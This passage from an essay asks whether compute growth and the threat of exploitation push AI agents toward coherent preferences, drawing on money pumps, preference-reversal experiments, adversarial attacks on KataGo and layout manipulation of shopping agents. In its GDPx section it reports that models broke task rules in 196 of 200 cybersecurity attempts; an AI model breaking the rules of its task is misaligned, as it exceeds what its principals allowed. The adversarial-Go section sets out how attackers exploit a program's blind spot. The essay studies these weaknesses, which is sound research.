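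AI systems could speed up this growth by helping to build their successors. Naam reports that METR estimates Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and that METR thinks AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these conclusions.

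### A world that is always bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, set out in 2024, suggests that an agent may always be smaller than the world around it, however fast it grows. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) describes an earlier talk in which Javed proposed that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act. In the podcast interview, Sutton gives the reason that the world contains many other agents.

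Suppose an agent and its competitor each have 1,000 bits of memory. The agent could need all 1,000 bits to represent the competitor's exact state, leaving none for anything else. If both get ten times as much memory, the agent could still need all of it. If there were ten such competitors, the agent could represent only one of them exactly, even using its whole memory.

Unlimited computation doesn't solve this problem either. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers a very broad class of environments, including every one a computer program could simulate. But no program can simulate AIXI itself. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, an AIXI agent that meets another AIXI agent is in an environment outside the class it considers.

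*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two properties that a simulation should have to capture the big world hypothesis. Increasing an agent's capacity should not bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives similar properties by treating the agent as part of its environment. Its example is the Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of the grid can act as an agent. Because the patch is finite, it can't produce every pattern of behaviour.

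Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent that always repeats one action scores close to zero, because its future behaviour is simple even without knowing its past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past behaviour doesn't help predict its future behaviour. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but learnable. The researchers prove that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity, and that if an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal stops learning, it does worse than it could.

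That result is limited to agents whose goal rewards continual adaptation. An agent whose only job is to sort invoices may not need to keep learning once it does this well. Extra capacity also did not always improve interactivity. In the experiments, a standard nonlinear network failed to sustain its interactivity score, while simpler linear networks sustained theirs and improved with more layers.

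The hypothesis concerns how well an agent can act. An agent with a simplified picture of the world can still be coherent about everything in that picture, but it can become incoherent when it replaces one simplification with another. Suppose a delivery agent can store a detailed map of only half a city. It learns to avoid a bridge in the north, then overwrites that map while working in the south. When it returns to the north, it uses the bridge again. Its choices conflict although nothing about the bridge has changed. A larger memory would prevent this in one city, but the problem would return if the company expanded to ten cities.

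The environment can also reduce how much an agent has to remember. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that if one observation guarantees that another came before it, an agent needs less information to represent its history. The delivery agent could similarly save a warning about the bridge in the company's files, though it would still have to look it up at the right moment.

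### Tasks that stay the same size

Some tasks, such as filling in an income tax form, don't grow as models get faster, so growing compute eventually becomes ample for them, however large the world is. The cost of doing work to a given standard is also falling quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). A user who was satisfied with the older model could spend the savings on a second and third attempt and compare the results.

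OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. This score is compatible with very different levels of consistency. If all the questions were equally hard, the model would be right 91 per cent of the time on each attempt, with scattered mistakes. Or it might always answer the same 62.5 per cent correctly and make the same mistakes on the rest, which would make it perfectly consistent.

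An agent can plan a long task in blocks, just as it can check its beliefs in groups, so long tasks need not take as much computation as exhaustive planning would require. The table compares exhaustive planning with planning in blocks for an agent that has ten options at each step.

| Steps | Plans to compare, whole task | Plans to compare, blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁵ | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 200,000 |
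| 20 | 10²⁰ | 400,000 |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 800,000 |

If an agent plans a task in blocks, the work grows only in proportion to the task's length, so compute that doubles every year can keep up with tasks that double in length every year. However, the choices made in different blocks may be inconsistent. Suppose an agent plans a twenty-day journey in four blocks and gives each a quarter of the budget. In an early block, where money is tight, it refuses to pay £50 to save a day. In the last block, it has money left over and pays £100 to save a day. It could have saved the same time for £50 less. Moving money between blocks would correct this, but the agent first has to compare them.

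### How errors build up over long tasks

Completing a long task is some evidence of consistency. A programming agent that stores dates in one format early in a task and in another format later will probably break its own program.

Suppose a single mistake ruins a task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time, while one with 99.9 per cent accuracy per step completes it 90 per cent of the time. An agent has to halve its error rate per step to double its horizon. If this model were accurate, METR's trend would mean that error rates on its tasks had been halving every four months.

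OpenAI's data on real research tasks can test the model. Tasks of four to eight hours are twice as long as tasks of two to four hours, so if errors compounded at a constant rate, the success rate for the longer tasks should be about the square of the rate for the shorter ones.

| Month (2026) | Success, 2–4 hours | Predicted, 4–8 hours | Actual, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
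| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Agents did much better on the longer tasks than the model predicts. This may be because they notice and correct some of their mistakes, or because success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam's estimate for short tasks supports the second explanation. If success depended only on task length, an agent that completes 46 per cent of three-hour tasks should complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting about 52 minutes, but Naam estimates that it reaches 80 per cent only at 16 minutes. Many failures must therefore have causes other than accumulated errors, such as a missing skill, so a longer horizon may partly reflect new skills. That makes it weaker evidence of growing consistency than the simple model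 implies.

Agents still fail most tasks on GDPx, which uses realistic workplaces and an eight-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 9.6 per cent. In finance, where an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, only Carbon scored above zero. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, so inconsistency is not the only cause of the failures. But the models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. In programming tests by Hägele and colleagues, errors were also less consistent in longer series of actions.

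### Whether extra reasoning closes the gap

If hard tasks only need more computation, a larger reasoning budget should raise accuracy on them to the level of easier tasks. Jain and Velingker (2026) tested this in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, using lists of about 26,000 made-up words. In the basic task, a model has to find the one place where five words in a row are in alphabetical order.

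Claude Opus 4.6 found the words 97 per cent of the time with high reasoning and 25 per cent with none. GPT-5.4 found them 62 per cent of the time with high reasoning and 2 per cent with none. The researchers then scattered eight decoys through the list, each with five words in order except for one swapped pair, and no model succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time. When the decoys were close to the right answer, Opus succeeded 98 per cent of the time, so it could distinguish the answer from the decoys once it was looking in the right place.

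GPT-5.4 became more accurate on both the basic task and the harder variants as its output limit rose, but it did much better on the basic task at every limit. At the largest limit, 128,000 tokens, it solved 92 per cent of the basic problems. When the researchers used shorter words, fitting 60,000 of them into the same number of tokens, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

A simple program that compares each word with the next would need only 2.3 times as many comparisons for the longer list. The model's difficulty therefore grew much faster than the number of comparisons. The model failed most often because it ran out of tokens, but more tokens did not always help. The researchers raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for five problems on which Opus had run out. On some it ran out again, and on others it produced 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

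Newer models have replaced these, and an agent that could write and run code might solve every variant with a few lines of code. The tests are better evidence of how well models find conflicts by reasoning alone. To find two contradictory statements in a long report, a model has to pick them out from thousands of others that nearly conflict, much as it had to pick out the right words from the decoys.

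### Competition and the compute spent on each decision

The compute available for each decision is the total compute divided by the number of decisions. If a company doubles its compute and triples the number of decisions its agents make, each decision gets a third less.

Competition on price encourages developers to reduce this amount further. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the professional assignments, at about 5 per cent of Fable's estimated cost per task. However, Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. On a separate set of long assignments, Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor with 22 per cent fewer output tokens. Buyers can easily compare prices and test scores. They are less likely to notice that an answer conflicts with one the same model gave three weeks earlier, so developers gain little by using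 compute to prevent such conflicts.

Cheaper compute also makes more checks for contradictions worthwhile, but somebody has to change the procedure to include them. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) notes that a long-lived agent may later gain access to cheaper computation, and that it may use its resources inefficiently if its way of computing is fixed.

In a direct contest, rivals may use more compute for each decision. If two trading firms profit by predicting each other's moves, each has a reason to match any increase in the other's compute. Both could end up with ten times as much and use all of it to predict each other, leaving their AI agents' other decisions as inconsistent as before.

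## Exploitation by others as pressure toward coherence

A trading firm that predicts a rival's move profits from that one move. It can make much more from a rival whose valuations contradict each other, by repeatedly buying from the rival at the low valuation and selling back at the high one. The threat of such losses might push AI systems towards coherence even where developers have no other reason to invest in it.

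### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. Otherwise, she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump (A) to two (B), two lumps to three (C), and three lumps to one. Suppose she starts with A and would pay $1 to swap any cup for one she prefers.

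1. She pays $1 to swap A for C.
2. She pays $1 to swap C for B.
3. She pays $1 to swap B for A.

She now has the cup she started with and is $3 poorer, and the seller can repeat the trades. Her preferences are circular because her sense of taste is limited, so a finer sense of taste might make them consistent.

The pump works only if she considers each trade without regard to earlier or later ones and never refuses a swap she would like. If she knows all the offers in advance, she can work backwards. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 poorer. She would rather stop at C, having paid $1, so she makes only the first swap and gets a cup she prefers to her original one.

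Gustafsson accepts this reply and constructs another pump that works on people who plan ahead. The seller makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the drinker accepts one. The first offer is to keep A for $1, the second is to swap A for B for free, and the third is to swap A for C for free. She knows she would accept the third offer, so she would accept the second, because she prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B, and she would rather pay $1 to keep A. So she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

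| Agent | Three swaps at $1 each | Payment offered first |
|---|---|---|
| Considers one offer at a time | A, $3 poorer | C, pays nothing |
| Plans ahead | C, $1 poorer | A, $1 poorer |
| Refuses every offer | A, pays nothing | A, pays nothing |

Foresight protects her from the original pump but makes her lose in the other. More computing power would not reliably protect her if she used it only to plan further ahead.

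Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could look at the whole series of offers and stick to a plan that avoids the loss. Gustafsson argues against such resolute agents, and says that his target is the structure of the preferences, not any one choice. His argument may show that circular preferences are irrational, but an exploiter still gains nothing from an agent that sticks to a safe plan, even if that agent is irrational.

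### Preferences with gaps

Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems to claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with less than it could have had. Thornley (2023) examined these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* and found none with this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects its axioms to a utility function but does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem deals with strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he says overlooks completeness. A follow-up post, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, states the claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

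Completeness fails when an agent has no preference between two things and still has none after one is slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. If she has the egg, a trader could offer her the album for it, and then offer the egg back for the album plus a dollar. She might accept both trades and end up a dollar poorer.

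She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, for example, she won't take it back if that leaves her a dollar poorer. Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her definite preferences are transitive and she can plan ahead over offers she knows about. The risk of exploitation therefore gives her a reason to adopt the rule, but not to decide whether she prefers the egg or the album.

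The coffee drinker would find the rule harder to follow. After swapping A for C, she would have to refuse B, which she prefers to C, because B is worse than the A she gave up. The threat of exploitation is therefore a better argument against circular preferences than against incomplete ones.

### When someone searches for the failures

Which procedure is resource-rational depends on which cases come up, and an exploiter makes the agent's worst cases come up more often.

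Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to quote prices for a million kinds of order. The agent's heuristic underprices 1,000 of them by $100 each. If every kind of order is equally likely, the shop loses an average of 10 cents an order. Calculating every price in full would cost $1 an order, so the heuristic is cheaper.

Now suppose one order in 20 comes from buyers who hunt for mistakes. Getting a quote takes them one cent's worth of effort, so finding an underpriced order takes about $10 worth, and they can then place that order repeatedly. The shop's average loss rises to about $5.10 an order, which makes the full calculation worthwhile. It would be worthwhile even if only one order in 100 came from such buyers.

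One cheaper option is for the shop to correct each mistake after someone exploits it. But correcting one leaves 999, so the next person hunting for mistakes needs 1,001 quotes on average to find one, instead of 1,000. Even after the shop has corrected half of them, finding another takes only about $20 worth of effort.

Or it could limit each customer to ten quotes. Only about 1 per cent of hunters would then find a mistake, and the average loss would fall to about 14 cents an order, even though the prices would be as inconsistent as before. If hunters could easily open new accounts, however, the limit would fail and the full calculation might again be the best choice.

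Acting unpredictably can also protect an agent from exploitation. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night, with $3,000 of goods behind one and $1,000 behind the other. If thieves choose doors at random, he should always watch the more valuable one. But a thief who knows he does this will always take the $1,000. If the guard instead watches the valuable door on a random three nights in four, the thief can expect only $750 from either door. This protection increases the variance of the guard's behaviour, because his choices on any two nights now differ 37.5 per cent of the time.

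### What people learn from losing money

Researchers have run money pumps on people using an inconsistency called preference reversal. They offer people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) explain in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* how a trader can exploit someone who prefers one ticket but puts a higher price on another. Suppose she has $2 and prefers a safer ticket to a long shot, but values the safer ticket at $3 and the long shot at $5. The trader sells her the long shot for $5, leaving her $3 in debt. He then swaps it for the safer ticket, which she prefers, and buys that ticket from her for $3. She ends up with no tickets and has lost her $2.

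Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through cycles of this kind. Arkes and colleagues report that the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, the number fell from 55 to 1 after three. These losses reduced reversals much more than the very high pay in Nairobi did, perhaps because they followed directly from the contradiction and made it obvious.

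*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that the lesson carried over to new pairs of bets. It also describes a 2003 experiment by Cherry and colleagues in which the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. But the main change was that people lowered their prices for long shots. They may have learned a single rule about long shots, which removes this contradiction without making them compare their other choices.

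In ordinary markets, contradictions seldom lead to losses so directly. Loomes and colleagues had 175 people value a long shot and a safer bet in repeated auctions, where nobody exploited inconsistent answers. They also measured the gap between people's selling and buying prices for the same bet.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
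| Average selling price minus buying price, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| People with reversals, using selling prices | 59 | 61 |
| People with reversals, using buying prices | 49 | 53 |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not become less common. In an auction, an error loses people money only if it leads to a bad trade. Someone who thinks a bet is worth £3 but bids £5 loses nothing if the price turns out to be £2. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience how an auction works, so they make fewer misguided attempts to bargain. That experience doesn't show them that they have valued a bet badly, for example by starting from the size of the prize and adjusting too little for the chance of winning it.

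Years of trading can remove a bias too. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In 2003, John List found no such effect among the most experienced sports card traders. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* proposes that uncertainty about trading itself may be the main cause of people's reluctance to trade. If so, experience may make people comfortable with trading without making their preferences more consistent in general. In a 2002 study that Loomes and colleagues cite, List found that professional card dealers made a different error, valuing a larger bundle below a smaller one.

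Loomes and colleagues also note that people probably avoid confidence tricks more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, than through consistent preferences. These habits work like the shop's limit on quotes.

### How often incoherence costs anything

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that contradictions harm people outside such experiments. In 107 articles on money pumps and related arguments, they found no case of someone being continually exploited because of circular preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle they violate, only four tested whether people lost anything through these reversals. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 specialists for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten studies, only one of which was both new to them and worth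 a closer look.

They caution that losses may occur despite the lack of evidence for them. Many researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to test, and those who tested for losses and found none may have had trouble publishing.

Some studies looked for a link between incoherence and loss and didn't find the expected one. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) measured beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. Among the 125 academics in the study, most of them economists, consistency had no correlation with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, of more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not. Both studies show the effects of incoherence only in settings where no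 one was trying to exploit the participants.

The environment in which people exploit each other may be a poor guide for AI systems. Finding a stranger's contradictions takes time, and the person may notice or walk away. But a program can ask an AI system thousands of questions, and if many customers use identical copies, they all have any weakness it finds.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

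In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go. These programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they played so badly that amateurs could beat them. Their best-known trick is to capture ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo judges poorly and fails to protect. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer.

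Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had added positions with the trap to its training games. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table shows some of the results and how much search the defending program used for each move. A dash means the comparison is not given here.

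| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker wins | Attacker's training compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known trap positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known trap positions, later version | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% | – |

Retraining worked well against attacks the program had already seen, but the program did not learn to avoid the general trap behind them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on that trap, with differences a human player would find trivial.

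More search also helped. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against a defender using 512 steps of search won only 4 per cent against one using 4,096, although other attackers still succeeded against far more search. When Tseng and colleagues increased the defender's search fourfold, from 256 to 1,024 steps, the attacker needed slightly more than four times as much training compute to succeed, mostly because it had to play its practice games against a slower opponent.

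An attacker, however, does most of its training once and can then use the same trick in every game, whereas the defender needs extra search at every move. But during the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A defender that could keep learning while attackers searched might therefore do better than these programs, which stayed fixed while attackers trained against them.

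These contests reward robustness rather than coherence. Like the desert forecaster, a program that always judged ring-shaped groups safe could be perfectly consistent and still lose. Its developers need to correct that judgement, which they can do without checking whether its other judgements are consistent with each other.

### Shopping agents and the order of products

AI shopping agents have a weakness closer to incoherence. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a product's position on the page strongly affected which one an agent bought, and that the effect differed between models. An agent may therefore choose one kettle over another, then reverse its choice when the two swap places. Upgrades also changed how models from the same developer behaved, so sellers would have to keep adapting their listings.

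The cause of such a reversal can be hard to identify, because moving a product on a shelf with numbered products usually changes its label as well as its place. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) introduces a method that separates both effects from a model's preference for the product itself. A developer needs to know which effect is responsible, because hiding the labels won't help an agent that favours the middle of the shelf.

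Even a successful fix may leave the agent's choices inconsistent. Suppose three kettles are equally good, but one costs $35 and the other two cost $30 each. An agent buys the kettle at the top of the page 50 per cent of the time, the middle one 30 per cent and the bottom one 20 per cent. If the seller of the $35 kettle pays for the top position, the agent's owner overpays by $2.50 on average.

If the agent shuffled the list before reading it, the average overpayment would fall to $1.67, and sellers would gain nothing by paying for the top position. But the chance that the agent picks different kettles on two attempts would rise from 62 to 67 per cent. Comparing the prices would remove the overpayment, but the agent would first have to work out that the kettles were equally good, which takes more computation than shuffling.

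The seller's search for such weaknesses can be cheap. If testing one page layout costs a cent, testing 5,000 costs $50, and if the developer upgrades the agent, the seller only has to spend another $50 to repeat the tests. A developer whose agent makes millions of purchases could afford far more testing. Whether it does depends partly on whether its customers notice overpaying by a dollar or two.
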